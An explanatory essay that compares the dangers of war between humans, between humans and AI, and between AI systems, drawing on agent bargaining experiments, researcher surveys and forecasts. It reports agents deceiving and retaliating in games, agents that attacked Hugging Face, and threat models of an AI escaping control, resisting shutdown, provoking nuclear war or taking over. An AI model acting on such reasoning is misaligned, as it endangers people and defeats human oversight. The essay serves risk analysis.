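Wyse and colleagues found that the agents did poorly on boards where only one of them needed help. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading, which suggests that AI agents can negotiate useful agreements when someone else enforces them. Two powerful AI systems at war might have no such enforcer, unless they built one together.

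Other bargaining experiments suggest current models are more likely to give in than to fight. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, agents built on GPT-4o, and specialised statistical agents. The statistical agents captured the most value. The GPT-4o agents could do as well as people but tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, while people cared more about fairness. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises experiments from 2024 in which general-purpose models often accepted offers when they had a better option, and made irrational concessions under pressure.

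Models can also be aggressive when the game rewards it. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes agents that deceived and retaliated against each other when their goals conflicted or resources were scarce. In Werewolf, a party game in which players hide their roles, models lied about theirs to eliminate rivals.

These results are very weak evidence about whether stronger AI systems would go to war. The researchers chose the agents' goals, and the agents could lose only points or a place in the game. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would rewrite its own code to bind itself, or build weapons against a rival. In the contract experiment, each model played only against itself, so the results don't show how systems from different developers would treat each other.

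The models' willingness to concede may not last either. Companies that use AI agents to negotiate will want agents that reject bad offers, so developers have a commercial reason to make them tougher. A tougher agent could get better deals from opponents that give in easily, but two tough agents might fail to reach a deal.

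## Which configuration is most dangerous: estimates and arguments

The most dangerous kind of conflict could be one that has never happened, if it would be bad enough and isn't too unlikely. A ranking based on past deaths would leave out that possibility. It would put human–human conflict far ahead, because wars between people have killed many millions, whereas AI agents that failed to reach a deal with each other have lost points in a game.

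Five measures matter when comparing the configurations: probability, severity, speed, closeness in time, and reversibility. Speed determines how long people have to intervene once a conflict starts, and closeness in time determines how long they have to prepare for it. Reversibility is whether the survivors could recover.

| | Human–human | Human–AI | AI–AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Dozens of wars a year, but no full-scale war between nuclear powers so far | Unknown, with no precedent | Unknown, and requires at least two powerful AI systems |
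| Severity | Possibly billions dead, but extinction is unlikely | Up to extinction | Up to extinction, even if neither side wants it |
| Speed | Minutes for missiles, years for famine | Anything from days to decades | Possibly too fast for people to follow |
| Reversibility | Survivors could probably rebuild | A victorious AI could prevent recovery | Depends on how the winner treats people |
| Closeness in time | Possible now | Once an AI can resist a shutdown | Probably later still |

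Conflict between humans is the most likely type and the nearest in time, while human–AI conflict and conflict between AI systems would be more severe and harder to reverse. Speed doesn't distinguish them well, since a nuclear exchange could be over within hours and an AI might spend years gaining influence. A single ranking requires choosing an outcome to avoid and estimating how likely each type of conflict is to cause it.

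### How the threshold changes the answer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a great-power war this century and a 2 per cent chance of a war between humans and AI. A great-power war would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and 1 per cent of those catastrophes would end in extinction. A human–AI war would have an 80 per cent chance of becoming a global catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance of ending in extinction.

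| | Great-power war | Human–AI war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the war | 30% | 2% |
| Share of such wars that are global catastrophes | 10% | 80% |
| Share of such wars that end in extinction | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance of a global catastrophe | 3% | 1.6% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.03% | 1% |

Great-power war is nearly twice as likely as human–AI war to cause a global catastrophe, but human–AI war is about 33 times as likely to cause extinction. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which war is more dangerous, because they may differ on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe humanity survives.

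The reversal doesn't depend on the exact figure of 2 per cent. If the chance of a human–AI war were above 3.75 per cent, that war would be the greater danger by both standards, and if it were below 0.06 per cent, great-power war would be. Anywhere between those two figures, the answer depends on the threshold. (Existential catastrophe also includes an AI takeover without mass death, which a comparison of wars leaves out.)

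### An early survey of researchers

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, asking which kinds of existential catastrophe from AI they found most likely. They received 75 replies and published a summary in 2021. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that it was each of five scenarios or some other scenario.

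| Scenario | Nearest configuration |
|---|---|
| A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world | Human–AI |
| Several AI systems learn to seek influence, and people lose control | Human–AI, perhaps with AI–AI conflict |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | None, because nobody has to fight |
| AI makes a war between people much worse | Human–human |
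| People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war | Human–human |

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for other scenarios was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied widely despite the similar medians for the five. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant a random answer.

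The results can't be used to rank the configurations. War between AI systems had no category of its own. The median respondent gave a total of 50 per cent to the first three scenarios, but that total includes the third, which doesn't require conflict. Respondents also answered on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, so their answers don't measure how likely one is.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and long before AI agents could work together to break into a company's computers.

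### What forecasters expect

More recent forecasts estimate the chance of global nuclear and AI catastrophes, but not the chance of a catastrophe from each of the three configurations. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together experts on various risks and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026.

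| Median estimates of a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% |
| AI: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| AI: experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI, if progress is slow: experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI, if progress is rapid: experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

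The superforecasters rated nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. Their answers also depended on whether the threshold was catastrophe or extinction, much as in the invented example. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9 per cent and of extinction at 1 per cent. The median for extinction through nuclear weapons was 0.074 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore accounted for roughly 44 per cent of the catastrophic risk but 7 per cent of the extinction risk. These shares are rough, because the medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total.

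An AI catastrophe can happen without a war between humans and AI. Some of the 2026 forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If they are right, a nuclear war could also count as an AI catastrophe. The same panel expected smaller AI disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, to come mostly from cyberattacks and from errors in power grids and other infrastructure, which can occur without any conflict. It expected military systems to be the next most common source.

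A newer study of nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the table's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 80 times higher.

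Forecasters disagree much more about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who held opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. With a gap that wide, any estimate of the danger depends far more on which group one trusts than on the details of the comparison.

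The superforecasters' and experts' track records don't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance of that happening so early. This is some reason to think their estimates of AI risk were too low, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But across all 38 questions the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and the most accurate forecasters did not share any particular view about long-term risks.

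### The case for human–human conflict

War between humans could cause a global catastrophe without any new technology. Governments already have nuclear weapons, enemies they might use them against, and plans for doing so. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that American war plans in the early 1960s implied up to 600 million deaths from a first strike, about a fifth of the people then alive.

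Famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. One group of climate scientists estimates that 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas would produce enough smoke to cripple farming worldwide. By one estimate, American and Chinese harvests of maize and wheat would fall by 20 to 40 per cent for the first five years, putting as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists dispute the models behind these estimates. Extinction is much less likely, and some analysts expect humanity to survive even a war that killed more than 90 per cent of people. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out or build a much worse society.

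Maas and colleagues ask how military AI could contribute to such a disaster. They count any event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many people. They think swarms of autonomous drones are unlikely to reach even this lower threshold soon.

Their figures for drones show how much the feasibility of an attack depends on the death toll used as the threshold. They cite an estimate that a small killer drone could cost $100. If half the drones each kill one person and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Killing a million people would take two million drones, about two-fifths of the number of consumer drones sold in 2020. But killing 800 million people would take 1.6 billion drones, more than 160 years of consumer sales at the rate forecast for 2030.

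Part of their reassurance is out of date. They cite a 2019 forecast that armies worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones in ten years. Russia reportedly launches up to ten Molniyas, which are cheap attack drones, towards Zaporizhzhia each day. At that upper rate, it would launch 2,000 towards this one city in 200 days. Using drones to kill a million people now looks more feasible than it did in 2023, but using them to kill a tenth of humanity still looks very far off.

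Maas and colleagues are more worried about nuclear weapons, and describe six ways AI could make their use more likely.

| AI's part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Software makes nuclear decisions | A false alarm leads to a launch |
| AI speeds up conflicts | Leaders have less time to check a warning |
| AI runs systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids | A failure spreads to the nuclear forces |
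| AI produces convincing disinformation | A third party tricks two states into fighting |
| Hackers use AI against nuclear command systems | A state mistakes a break-in for the start of an attack |
| AI helps to find hidden submarines and missiles | A state strikes first because it thinks it can destroy the other side's weapons |

They note that few states seem interested in automating launches, so the other five routes probably matter more. They don't estimate how likely any of the six is.

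This leaves open how much of the danger is due to AI. Suppose the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would be 5 per cent without AI and is 6 per cent with it. The whole 6 per cent matters to someone who wants to know which conflict is most likely to kill them, but AI accounts for only one percentage point. Human–human conflict could therefore be the most dangerous configuration overall even if AI does little to make it worse.

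### The case for conflicts with AI as a party

A human conqueror usually wants something from the people it defeats, such as taxes, work or obedience. It also needs farmland and clean air for its own population. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories might need none of these. It might gain by killing everyone, because only people could build a rival AI. Recovery would also be harder. Survivors of a nuclear war would face hunger and cold, but survivors of a lost war against an AI would also face an enemy that could stop them from rebuilding.

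The weakness of this case is that it assumes an AI with goals that conflict with people's, enough power to win, and no further use for human workers. No known system meets the last two conditions, and Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade suggests that even a very capable AI might want to keep people alive. Even at a low probability, this conflict could be the most likely to cause extinction, but there are no past wars of this kind from which to estimate that probability.

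In a war between AI systems, it might be that neither side cares what happens to people. In a war between states, each government has a population to protect, and in a war between humans and AI, at least one side is trying to keep people alive.

People would probably stop a war between AI systems unless they had already lost control of both. If that loss were permanent, it would already be an existential catastrophe, and the war would then add many deaths but little to the chance of such a catastrophe. The exception is a war that breaks out early, between systems too weak to rule over people but strong enough to do terrible damage. AI–AI war therefore seems the least likely of the three to be the original cause of a disaster, though it could kill the most people.

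### An answer that changes with AI's power

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that no single kind of catastrophe dominates throughout the development of AI. They classify disasters by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause them.

| Level of AI | Examples of catastrophes | Main configuration |
|---|---|---|
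| Narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks | Drone swarms, computer viruses that attack infrastructure, failures of nuclear warning systems | Human–human |
| Young AI, slightly above human level and able to improve itself | An AI kills people to escape control or to stop rivals from appearing | Human–AI, with some AI–AI |
| Mature AI, which controls the world | An AI uses the Earth for materials, stops working, or enters a cold war with another AI | AI–AI, or no conflict at all |

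They expect the risk to be highest between the creation of the first self-improving AI and the moment one AI, or a group of them, gains power over the world. A young AI would be short of time, because its owners might switch it off and rivals might overtake it. So even an AI with good intentions might act much like a hostile one until it was safe from these threats.

A young AI would also have only crude weapons. It might provoke a nuclear war or release a simple biological weapon, whereas a more advanced AI could perhaps take over without killing anyone. So a more powerful AI wouldn't necessarily kill more people.

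The classification is useful because it explains why people who imagine different kinds of AI reach different answers. However, Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, so a war that killed a billion people without ending civilisation would not count. They also leave the relative probabilities to future work.

The levels also overlap more than the table shows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal their developer had not intended, yet they were far from able to resist a shutdown. The earlier dangers would also remain when the later ones arrived. For example, nuclear weapons would still exist when a young AI appeared, and the AI could try to make people use them.

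### When one conflict leads to another

The configurations can also interact, since a war between states could hasten the release of unsafe AI. Maas and colleagues warn that states racing for a nuclear advantage may put speed ahead of safety and adopt AI before it is reliable, a gamble that Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, called "technology roulette". The temptation would be stronger in wartime, because a government that expects to lose the war has less to fear from a system that might fail.

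Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a great-power war. If it happens, governments rush out untested systems, and the chance that a misaligned AI later causes a catastrophe is 4 per cent. If it doesn't, that chance is 1 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 per cent. Preventing the war would reduce it to 1 per cent, so the war accounts for almost half of the risk from AI. A ranking based only on who did the killing would assign all of that risk to human–AI conflict.

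These numbers depend on the assumption that the war itself causes the rush. If hostility between the two states causes both the war and the rush, they might race just as recklessly without fighting, and preventing the war would help less. A war could also delay dangerous AI by destroying chip factories and data centres.

The three types of conflict can also lead to one another in other orders. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that starts a nuclear war so that its operators will release it in the hope that it will help them win. They also suggest that the owners of an escaped AI might send a copy to hunt it down, which could turn a human–AI conflict into one between AI systems. Adding up the risks of all three configurations would count such disasters more than once.

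A ranking still has some use if it specifies the outcome and the period. War between humans is the most likely of the three to cause a global catastrophe in the next few years, unless AI progresses very quickly, because the weapons and disputes already exist. Over the rest of the century, conflict between humans and AI looks more likely to cause human extinction, mainly because a victorious AI might have no use for people and could stop them from recovering. This second judgement is much less certain because there has never been a war between humans and AI.

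Knowing how a policy affects all three types of conflict is more useful for deciding what to do than knowing which type is most dangerous. Keeping unreliable AI out of nuclear command systems would make an accidental war less likely and remove one way a misaligned AI could start a war. A crash programme to build powerful AI before a rival does might prevent defeat in a war between states, but it could also frighten the rival into attacking and leave less time to check whether the AI is safe.
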